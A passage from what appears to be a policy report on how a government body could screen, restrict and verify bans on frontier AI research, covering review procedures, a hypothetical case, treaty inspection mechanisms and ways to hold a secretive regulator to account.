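If the classifier were right about 99 percent of harmless submissions and everything else stayed the same, it would raise 199 false alarms instead of 995. The experts would have 294 cases to review, which would take 5,880 hours, the work of three to four reviewers. Improving the classifier's accuracy on restricted work instead would reduce the number of missed projects but hardly change the workload.

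Random checks would be a poor way to find the five missed projects, because reviewers would have to read nearly 3,800 of the 18,910 cleared submissions on average to find one. Reviewers would do better to read the submissions that the classifier almost flagged. The calculation also assumes that applicants describe their work honestly. A team that knows what the classifier looks for can disguise its work, so the body should ask for code and test results as well as a summary.

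Another option is to have universities and companies do the first screening. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposes AI committees modeled mainly on the biosafety committees at research institutions, with more scrutiny for riskier projects. She counts nearly 12,000 registered boards that review research on human subjects, which can exempt harmless projects from full review. Local committees know the work and would reduce the government body's workload. But a company would pay its own committee's members, and sending sensitive methods to thousands of committees would make leaks more likely. Local committees are therefore better suited to clearing routine work than to judging a promising new training method.

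### Expert review and the hearing

For a flagged AI project, the experts' main job is to find out whether the method works and how much it helps at larger scales. The NSABB members had to vote while they still disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do. An AI body can often settle such a disagreement by running the code itself, if it has enough chips and can keep the method secure.

The body could publish its reviewers' qualifications but withhold their names if they face threats. The applicant should still be able to object to a reviewer who works for a competitor, so the body would need a confidential way to check for conflicts of interest.

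Researchers should see the experts' findings before the decision and be able to answer them. In the H5N1 case, the authors gave the board data it had lacked in December. But researchers also know the subject better than most people questioning them, and they want to publish. The body could ask one member of staff to make the best case for restriction at every hearing, which would partly address Osterholm's complaint about one-sided meetings. When nobody on the staff expects a project to be dangerous, a written exchange should be enough.

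### Burden of proof, votes and deadlines

The NSABB presumed that scientists should be free to publish. It would advise against publication only if someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk", or if no benefit could justify the danger. Under P3CO, the burden was on the researchers, whose project had to satisfy all eight criteria before the group would recommend it.

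An AI body could put the burden of proof on the applicant when deciding whether to allow an experiment, and on itself when restricting publication, where American courts would demand strong evidence from it anyway. Applicants should have to prove only things they can know, since nobody could prove that a training method will never contribute to superintelligence. For example, they should have to show how they will secure the method and why they can't answer their research question with existing models, much as Britain's embryo authority asks why a project needs human embryos.

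The rules should also state how many votes each outcome needs. Fouchier's paper got exactly two-thirds of the vote. If the board had needed three-quarters to recommend publication, six members could have kept the paper back.

The body can approve part of a project or approve it with conditions. P3CO reviewers asked for changes to two projects and separated the risky part of another. The funding agency could enforce these conditions through the grant. A company spending its own money has no grant, so an AI body would need to write its conditions into the license.

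The most difficult choice is the default rule, which determines what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. Automatic approval lets dangerous projects go ahead whenever the staff fall behind, while automatic refusal lets officials block research by doing nothing. In the example above, if the body had ten reviewers instead of 13, they could examine only 850 of the 1,090 flagged submissions, and the default rule would decide the other 240, or 22 percent.

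Under US law, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the regulator receives its application, unless the regulator puts the trial on hold. Allowing trials by default works best when the regulator can quickly recognize the worst cases and stop a trial later if patients are harmed. Stopping an AI project later is less useful if the team has already learned how to build something dangerous.

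One compromise would be to let unflagged projects start automatically after five days, but hold flagged ones for up to 90 days. If the body still hadn't decided, the case would go to its chair, who would have 14 days to act. If the chair didn't act either, the team could start small tests under standard security conditions, but not the full project. This would give researchers some protection against endless delay, without allowing the most dangerous work to start because of a backlog. A ban on publication would follow the 14-day timetable suggested earlier.

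### A worked application

In this hypothetical case, the body treats a training method as controlled if it reduces compute by a factor of at least 1.5 in a run of 10²² FLOP, and as prohibited if it reduces compute by a factor of ten or more. Anything already public is exempt.

1. **Application, day 0.** A team at an American university has a method that halves the cost of training a language model in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. It wants to test the method once at 10²³ FLOP, a size that needs approval under the MIRI draft's limits, and then publish. The team submits its code, its results and a security plan.

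2. **Screening, day 2.** The classifier flags the application because the method works on general-purpose models. An official reads the summary and agrees.

3. **Expert review, days 3 to 35.** Two experts test the method on the body's own cluster. A run of 10²² FLOP takes between four and five days on 64 H100 chips at typical efficiency. They confirm the twofold saving in small runs but find a 2.5-fold saving in the larger one, so the method improves with scale.

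4. **Hearing, day 45.** The team points out that its method has two parts and that another group posted the first part online last year. The experts test that part alone and find that it saves 1.4-fold at both sizes. The unpublished part therefore saves about 1.8-fold in the larger run (2.5 / 1.4). The official arguing for restriction replies that the saving may keep growing. If the trend continued, the unpublished part would save about 2.8-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP, though two measurements are weak evidence for a trend.

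5. **Decision, day 60.** By four votes to one, the body classifies the unpublished part as controlled and approves the larger test. The team must use a secure cluster, stop if the unpublished part saves more than threefold, and report the result. It must also promise to withhold the unpublished part for six months. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a 1.8-fold saving is worth ln 1.8 / ln 3 = 0.54 years, or a little over six months of ordinary progress. The first part stays unrestricted because it is already public.

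6. **Reasons, day 65.** The team receives the full decision and can appeal. The public version gives the vote, the conditions and the size of the saving, but doesn't describe the method. It includes the dissenting member's view that another group will probably find the second part within months, so the delay will achieve little.

The team could reject these terms, give up the larger run and publish its small-scale results at once. An American court would be very unlikely to block publication, given the legal test for prior restraints. The body gets its six months only because the team wants to do the larger run.

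## Detecting breaches and coordinating with other countries

The team in that example applied for permission and reported its results, but the body also has to find teams that do prohibited research without applying. Under a treaty, each country will want to know that the others are finding such teams within their own borders.

### Why research is harder to find than chips

A large AI data center is hard to hide because it fills a big building and uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate centers with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them.

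Research may need far fewer chips. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett, a colleague of Scher's at MIRI, found that about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. At the efficiency the draft treaty assumes, eight H100s could do the necessary computation in a day and a half. Few people own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

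The other half of the innovations needed more computation, and a small test often doesn't show whether an idea is good. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones. The work of Gundlach and colleagues on scale supports the same conclusion. A secret team could therefore find promising methods on eight chips but would need many more to learn which ones matter, which would make it easier to detect. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computation limits frontier research, so it is hard to say how large a secret project would have to grow.

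The number of people to watch is also uncertain, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it is in the tens of thousands. The papers and announcements for six leading models list 2,708 contributors. To allow for firms such as Anthropic that don't publish full lists, Scher and colleagues put the technical staff at the top companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In 2025 David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

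All these counts assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, and software is much easier to copy and hide than a scientist. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models couldn't advance AI research much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on whether anyone was training new ones. Once models can do AI research, inspectors also have to check what people are using them for.

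### The 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify a ban. He uses "restricted research" to mean only banned work, so the mechanisms are meant to detect banned research. Some do this by monitoring controlled research, which can look very similar to it.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | Small projects leave few traces |
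| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registered research plans | They cover only organizations the authorities know about |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people ask models to do | Much of the technology needs more development |
| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Securing algorithms and data, keeping research-capable models from spreading | They delay secret projects but can't show that none exist |

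Five of the 28 entries are not verification in the usual sense. For example, a government might cap computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data so that the model can't do AI research well. That would make secret research harder, but it would also deprive ordinary programmers of a useful tool. Other entries are weak. One is lie-detector tests, which the CIA and NSA give all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

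Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects, and automated checks would be best for declared organizations. He also values reviewing the training runs at monitored data centers, because this would keep prohibited methods off the largest clusters even if nobody found the people who invented them.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A whistleblower channel is cheap and intrudes little on anyone's privacy, since it relies on people who already know about a project. Its chance of success depends heavily on how many people that is. If each member of a project has an independent probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* members does so is

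1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person on a secret project independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it within a year, a project of 200 people has an 87 percent chance of exposure in that time. The chance is 18 percent for 20 people and 3 percent for three people working with capable AI systems. Real projects would probably keep secrets better than this, because they would choose loyal staff.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding informants. It pays them between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI body would need a separate fund, because a secret laboratory might have no money to pay a fine. Scher and colleagues warn that some governments may see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

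Informants also need protection from their own governments. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear center, described the country's weapons program to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. The draft treaty would void contracts that forbid employees from reporting violations and would have countries offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

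Interviews can reach people who wouldn't come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in nearby fields. If two interviewers spent two hours with each researcher once a year, interviewing 5,000 researchers would take 20,000 staff hours, or about 12 full-time staff. Interviewing 70,000 would take about 165 staff.

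Interviews are more intrusive, since most of the researchers questioned would not be suspected of anything. The draft lets a researcher's own government observe the interview to prevent misconduct, but this may also stop the researcher from talking. Before the 2003 invasion, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN weapons inspectors without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would let anyone who might face prosecution refuse to answer unless the government granted immunity.

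### Auditors, registered plans and automated review

Resident auditors would work full-time inside the organizations most able to break the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, normally two at each. Placing two auditors in each of 50 AI organizations would cost $40 million a year, at $400,000 per auditor.

The auditors would see unpublished methods and overhear conversations unrelated to the ban. Under the draft, they would come from the United States and China, so Chinese officials might work inside American laboratories and vice versa. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. A purely national body could use its own country's citizens, which would reduce the risk of espionage but give other countries no assurance.

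Researchers already register their plans in advance for studies on human subjects and for drug trials. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. It also removes an excuse, because if prohibited work turns up in a registered laboratory, either the officials misclassified the plan or the team didn't register it. Registration would delay research, though automated screening could shorten the delay. Researchers would also have to trust the government with their best ideas, so the register would need strong security.

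Publication rules can get researchers to register their work without inspections. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients, and registrations rose sharply. AI journals and conferences could likewise refuse to publish research that was not registered before it began. This would work for academics, who need to publish, but not for companies that keep their methods secret.

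With automated code review, an AI system would read all the code at a high-risk organization and report only possible violations to inspectors. Software companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. Automated review intrudes less than having a human read everything, provided the system discloses nothing else. Inspectors would still need assurance that every required review took place and that the system was competent and had not been manipulated, and neither is easy to prove to a suspicious foreign government. People would also have to check false alarms. If a laboratory made 10,000 code changes a week and the system wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, that would mean 100 extra checks a week.

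A new body could start with whistleblower channels and interviews, which Scher considers straightforward to set up. It could add registration once it has staff to read the plans. Scher lists automated code review first among the mechanisms for declared organizations, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Prison terms and transition pay

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the harshest penalties of the American AI proposals. Sanders and Casar compare its maximum prison term of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which means it must dissolve, lose its charter and stop doing business for good, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

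Senator Hawley's bill against Chinese AI would also allow up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, penalties it borrows from US export law. CoinGeek points out that the bill could cover someone who downloads the DeepSeek app, though experts thought this unlikely. A long maximum sentence is more troubling when the offense is broadly defined. The MIRI draft leaves each country to choose penalties that are proportionate and deter violations.

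Longer prison sentences may not deter much. A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which Scher cites, found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If the body has little chance of finding an eight-chip project, better detection would probably help more than raising the maximum sentence from 10 years to 20. Severe penalties also make it more important to protect researchers who promptly report an accidental discovery.

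Dissolving a company has similar problems. A technology company may run email and cloud services for millions of people who have nothing to do with its AI laboratory, so officials would hesitate to shut it down. Its researchers would also still know its methods after it was dissolved. The body needs milder penalties that it is willing to use, such as suspending a license or imposing a fine based on revenue.

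Penalties also do nothing for researchers who obey the ban and lose their jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, paid these scientists to do civilian research. In 2005, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, which found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to consider it, although they may have had better prospects anyway.

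Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for keeping AI researchers employed, but their articles on research do not require paying anyone. Paying 5,000 people $300,000 a year would cost $1.5 billion annually, 15 times what the Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI. Paying only the few hundred most critical researchers would cost far less. Governments could make payment conditional on regular interviews and on reporting any new job, so the body would also know where the most capable people are working. Some researchers could move into safety research or become auditors.

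A body that can afford to should use both pay and prison sentences, because pay won't influence someone who believes building superintelligence is a duty, and prison sentences won't affect someone who has already moved to a country outside the treaty.

### The institutions in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft divides the work among three levels. At the top, the Executive Council of the United States and China sets policy and the budget, and can act only by consensus. It appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

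The technical body has seven divisions. One is Research Controls, another tracks chips, and a third gathers intelligence that member countries supply. Below the technical body, each country has a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. A national deciding body could become this agency, but it would lose the final say over what is restricted.

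Suppose the division considers a new category, methods that use one AI model to choose training data for another. A Japanese university has been using such a method to build a medical model.

1. The university asks Japan's agency whether it may continue, and the agency passes the question to the Research Controls division.
2. The division decides to prohibit the whole category. Japan has a representative there, but the draft gives no voting rule, so it isn't clear whether the others can outvote Japan.
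3. China wants the category to be controlled instead, and vetoes the prohibition. The United States could veto China's alternative in turn. The method would then stay unrestricted, except during any 30-day emergency order.
4. The two countries compromise on controlled status. Japan must now monitor the university's work and make it available to the division.
5. A year later the United States suspects the university of improving general-purpose models. Japan has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
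6. The explanation doesn't satisfy the United States, which asks for a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. If China agrees, Japan must open the site within 24 hours to inspectors whom both Japan and the United States have approved.
7. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make Japan give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities.

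The vetoes make existing rules hard to change. A deadlock leaves a new method unrestricted, but it also keeps an old prohibition in force after most countries think it has become pointless. The draft sets short deadlines for the accused country and none for the council.

The procedure is also one-sided. If Japan suspected an American laboratory, it could ask for an inspection, but the United States could block it by refusing consent in the council. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other, and the technical body must give both countries everything it learns.

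### How the nuclear and chemical agencies differ

Scher and colleagues model the Executive Council on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The UN Security Council is a closer comparison, because the IAEA board has 35 member countries and no vetoes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also works without vetoes.

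| | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 35 countries | 41 countries | United States and China at first |
| Veto | None | None | One for each member |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Special inspection, at the agency's request | Challenge inspection, unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it | Challenge inspection, only if every council member agrees |
| Record | North Korea refused one in 1993 | Never used | Not in force |

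Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no country has ever requested one, according to Scher. After the Novichok attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not ask it to inspect a site in Russia. Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some violations, but the lack of requests doesn't show whether it does.

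National law can weaken a treaty's inspection powers. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An AI treaty would probably face demands for the same exception, since many of the sites to be inspected would hold trade secrets or military software.

Both agencies mostly monitor physical things. The IAEA covers more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Its closest equivalent to research monitoring is the Additional Protocol, which many countries have accepted since 1997 and which requires them to declare certain research on nuclear fuel even when no nuclear material is involved. IAEA staff also read the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. An AI division could copy both practices, but nuclear inspectors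 can follow up a suspicious paper by testing a site for traces of uranium, and algorithms leave no comparable physical evidence.

### Objections from excluded countries and from doubters

A country outside the council would accept restrictions it couldn't block and inspections that the two strongest members could avoid. It might also be bound by terms it never agreed to, because the council can amend the treaty by its own consensus. To withdraw, it would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

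Two-tier treaties have lost important countries. India rejected the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and India later built its own. Scher and colleagues answer that a small council can act quickly and could later admit countries with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would have a good claim to a seat. Treaty members would also keep access to AI chips, and council members would pay the regular budget. These are real benefits, but they don't give a smaller country a vote. The treaty could leave emergencies to the council and require a majority of all parties for amendments and lasting changes to the research categories.

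Other critics doubt that anyone can verify a research ban. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be and considers unknown data centers the hardest problem. A treaty could still be worthwhile if small projects escaped notice at first, as long as inspectors found them before they became dangerous. That depends on how much computation the last steps require, which is still unknown.

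Verification can also produce false accusations. Scher cites a 2004 British review for the methods intelligence agencies have used to find secret weapons programs. The British government ordered that review after the invasion of Iraq, when inspectors failed to find the weapons that intelligence had described. The MIRI draft would allow a country to attack another country's AI facilities on "credible evidence", and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

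Governments could test some of these methods before signing an agreement. In the late 1980s, while diplomats were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites. A national AI body could authorize a few teams to run small, harmless projects in secret, then count how many its inspectors found and how many innocent laboratories they accused.

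## Holding the body to account when its evidence is secret

A team that loses its case will want to know why, and so will others who work on similar methods, but the body can't always tell them. Suppose it refuses to allow a large test of a method because the method saves more computation at larger scales. If it publishes that reason with a description of the method, other laboratories will learn what to try next.

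The applicant invented the method, so it already knows most of the technical evidence. But a refusal may rest on evidence the applicant has never seen and so can't answer, such as intelligence about a foreign program or a rival's unpublished method that would be dangerous in combination with the applicant's own. Outsiders see neither the evidence nor the method, so they can't tell a sound refusal from a careless one.

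The possible remedies range from a second look by the same officials to the loss of the power itself.

### A second look by the same officials

An inventor who thinks a patent secrecy order is mistaken can ask the agency that requested it to reconsider, petition the commissioner of patents, and then appeal to the secretary of commerce (Maune, *Patent Secrecy Orders*, 2012). But the patent office can't lift an order until the agency agrees, which weakens the petition (House Committee on Government Operations, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, 1980).

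Agencies can also forget to lift a secrecy order. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on their patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

Reconsideration is still useful because it can correct an obvious mistake in days, for example when the applicant shows that someone has already published the method. An AI body should give the file to staff who took no part in the first decision and require them to answer within two weeks.

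### An independent appeals panel

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995, can overrule the agency that classified a document. Its members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the director of national intelligence and the national security advisor. They decide by majority vote. Through fiscal 2015 they reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017).

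The later figures below come from ISCAP (2019) and the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Appeals decided | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret | Appeals waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 37 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 24 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 1,286 |
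| 2024 | 14 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | about 1,200 |

The panel released more information from 77 percent of the documents in 2018, 53 percent in 2019 and 79 percent in 2024. These figures don't show that agencies wrongly classify most documents, because people appeal when they expect to win and many of the documents are old. In fiscal 2024, for example, the panel decided an appeal about American involvement in Laos in 1961. Still, the agencies had already had the chance to release these documents, so internal reconsideration probably misses a lot that could be released.

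ISCAP's weakness is delay. The number of appeals waiting rose from 221 in fiscal 2010 to 1,286 in fiscal 2019, while yearly decisions fell from 49 to 24. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. At that rate the backlog would shrink by 24 appeals a year and take 50 years to clear. The Laos appeal has a case number from 2014.

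An AI researcher can't wait ten years for a ruling, because methods that improve threefold a year match a tenfold saving in about two years. An AI appeals panel would need full-time members, technical staff and a deadline of perhaps 30 days. If the body refused 200 projects a year and half the applicants appealed, the panel would have to decide about two cases a week.

### A court that can read the evidence

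A president can't fire federal judges, but they can do little to hold the body to account unless they read its secret evidence. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a B-29 bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died, although no judge had read the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

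Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court read secret evidence. Congress created the court in 1978 to decide whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists, and it normally hears only the government's side. The court turned down about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

The approval rate depends heavily on what officials count. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications. In 2025 the court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, and changed the terms of eight. The government has to submit a draft at least a week before the final application, and the federal courts' count includes changes to these drafts, as well as drafts the government dropped after a warning from the court. On that count, the court received 257 applications for surveillance or searches in 2025.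 It granted 157 unchanged (61 percent), modified 82 (32 percent), refused 15 in part and refused three completely. In 2024 it did not completely refuse any of the 352 applications, but granted about three-quarters unchanged, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

The judges therefore do review the applications, but these figures don't show whether the judges' approvals were correct. A court for AI cases would have an advantage because the applicant could attend most of the hearing, leaving only for the secret part. The statute should give applicants this review when the body refuses an experiment. Even without such a provision, the *Freedman* safeguards would require a judge to promptly review an order against publication.

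### Compensation when the secret cannot come out

A court can compensate people affected by a secret decision without revealing anything, but patent secrecy orders show that this remedy may reach few of them. By 1980 the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders, but inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945. Nine claims led to some payment, ten were denied, and the rest were still open.

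The main obstacle to compensation is proving a loss. James Linick, an engineer, asked for $2.5 million over secrecy orders on three patent applications for guided munitions. The Army took almost three years to answer his first claim. He had sold earlier patents to the Swedish company Bofors for $2 million, but he couldn't show that any customer wanted the new inventions, as Judge Wheeler explained in *Linick v. USA* (2012). The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret* calls this a Catch-22, because inventors can't establish a market for an invention they aren't allowed to describe. The judge did have some better evidence, since Linick had looked for buyers before the first order and found none.

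The law also weakens an inventor's bargaining position. If the two sides can't settle, the agency may pay at most 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest. Maune suggests a compensation board that would reimburse development costs whether or not the government uses the invention. This would suit AI research because the bill for renting computers shows what the computing cost. The payments wouldn't replace the profits a company had hoped for, but they could reach a university team within weeks.

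### A cleared advocate for the absent side

In 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act gave the surveillance court a group of outside advisers with security clearances. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate. In 2024 the surveillance court and its appeals court made seven appointments, of five people, and never made that finding. Even if each appointment was in a separate case, advisers were appointed for only 2 percent of the year's applications. In 2024 Congress also extended the requirement to the court's review of Section 702, a program that collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants.

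These advisers help the court and don't represent the person under surveillance. In Britain, by contrast, security-cleared lawyers called *special advocates* have argued on behalf of people excluded from closed hearings since 1997, at first in immigration cases. Once advocates have seen the secret evidence, they need permission to discuss the case with the person they argue for. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, had to be told enough of the case against them to give their advocates useful instructions.

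An AI body could follow the same rule and give applicants the gist of secret evidence, but sometimes the gist itself is secret. For example, telling a company that a rival's unpublished method would multiply the company's own saving reveals that the method exists. In such a case, the advocate would need a security-cleared engineer who could test the two methods together and challenge the body's figures in the closed hearing.

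### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency, can examine its records, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. An inspector general can find errors that a court misses. The surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and in December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in them.

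Horowitz's staff then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the supporting files for four of them, and his staff found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in the other 25. The department later told the court that only two of the errors were material. Unlike the judges who had read the applications, Horowitz's staff could compare them with the FBI's own files.

Inspectors general can't reverse a decision, and they can lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the eight who sued.

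### Legislative committees

A legislative committee can question officials in secret and cut their budget, but its members need expert help. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate a secret surveillance program because he wasn't allowed to consult staff or lawyers. A committee that oversees AI research would need its own engineers with security clearances.

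A committee can also notice what officials have come to take for granted. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that secrecy orders had stayed in force for 27 years with no review required, because the law tied them to the emergency President Truman declared in 1950. No court had ever examined whether an order was appropriate, and neither the patent office nor the armed services' patent board tracked how much compensation inventors had received. Congress left the law largely unchanged, and more orders are in force now than at any time the committee described.

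### Powers that lapse unless renewed

Since 1979, each secrecy order has expired after a year unless the agency renewed it. Renewal is nearly automatic because the agency that wanted the order makes the decision. According to FAS figures, agencies lifted none of the roughly 5,900 orders in fiscal 2021 and only 81 in the five years to fiscal 2024.

Deadlines have had more effect when Congress had to vote. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records, and the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. With the power due to expire in June 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and created the outside advisers. The deadline was only one cause, since Edward Snowden had exposed the program in 2013 and an appeals court had just ruled it unlawful. At the next deadline, in March 2020, Congress failed to agree, and the FBI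 went back to a narrower power from 1998, except in investigations already under way. It made three applications for business records in 2025.

In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years. FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database to search* (2025). These searches had been falling since the FBI changed its search system in 2021, so the 2024 law explains at most part of the drop.

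Under an AI statute, the legislature should decide on renewal after receiving the inspector general's report. If the vote fails, existing orders could continue for six months so that a deadlock doesn't release every restricted method at once.

### Estimates of over-classification

Officials who know the secrecy system well think far too much is classified. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior security official at the Defense Department, estimated that about half of classified information was over-classified. William Leonard, then head of the Information Security Oversight Office, thought the share was somewhat higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been secret.

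All three were giving impressions from experience. None had drawn a random sample or applied an agreed test, so the figures are only rough evidence of a large problem. The Information Security Oversight Office inspects agencies' classification guides, and found faults in eight of the nine it examined in fiscal 2024. Three of the guides gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. Secrecy is harder to challenge when the reason is missing, though a missing reason doesn't prove that the information should be public.

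An AI body could measure its own errors more reliably. Each year the inspector general could draw 100 decisions at random and give the files to outside experts who don't know the outcome. If the experts disagreed with 30 of the decisions, the rate of disagreement across all the body's decisions that year would probably be between 21 and 39 percent.

### Drift toward refusal, and toward the companies

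Over-classification has a simple cause. An official who releases a dangerous secret may lose their job, while one who withholds a harmless document is unlikely to hear about it again. An AI body would face the same incentive. Let *p* be the chance that a project does serious harm, *H* the size of that harm and *V* the value lost if the body refuses. Approval makes sense when

p < V / H.

An official who takes full blame for the harm but feels only a fraction *f* of the lost value will approve only when

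p < f × V / H.

If the harm would be 1,000 times the value, a sensible body accepts a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, but an official with *f* = 0.1 refuses anything above 1 in 10,000.

Drug regulation gives this argument some support. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received a presidential medal in 1962 for holding up approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify than those harmed by a bad one. But the bias isn't uniform. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the FDA's usual statistical standard was too strict for deadly diseases with few treatments and too lenient for milder ones.

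Officials may have less incentive to refuse AI research when its harms are hard to trace back to their approval. If the body approves an optimizer and another laboratory uses it years later to train a dangerous model, the public may never connect the two. Officials would then have little to fear from approving a method, and would be more cautious about an experiment that might fail in public.

Companies can also sway a regulator toward approval. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI body would depend on a few companies for experts and information, but conflict-of-interest rules cover only the body's own members and staff.

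Both drifts can happen at once. A body that refuses too many university projects and approves too many from large companies may still have an ordinary overall approval rate. The inspector general could check for this by comparing approval rates for company and university projects whose methods have similar measured savings. If 80 of 100 company projects won approval and only 60 of 100 university projects did, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. Better security at the companies might still explain it, so the inspector should also ask experts to judge some of the files with the applicants' names removed.

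Ordinary appeals bias the body further toward approving projects, because only refusals get appealed. A dissenting member of the body or the inspector general should therefore be able to send an approval to the appeals panel before the project starts.

### A model annual report

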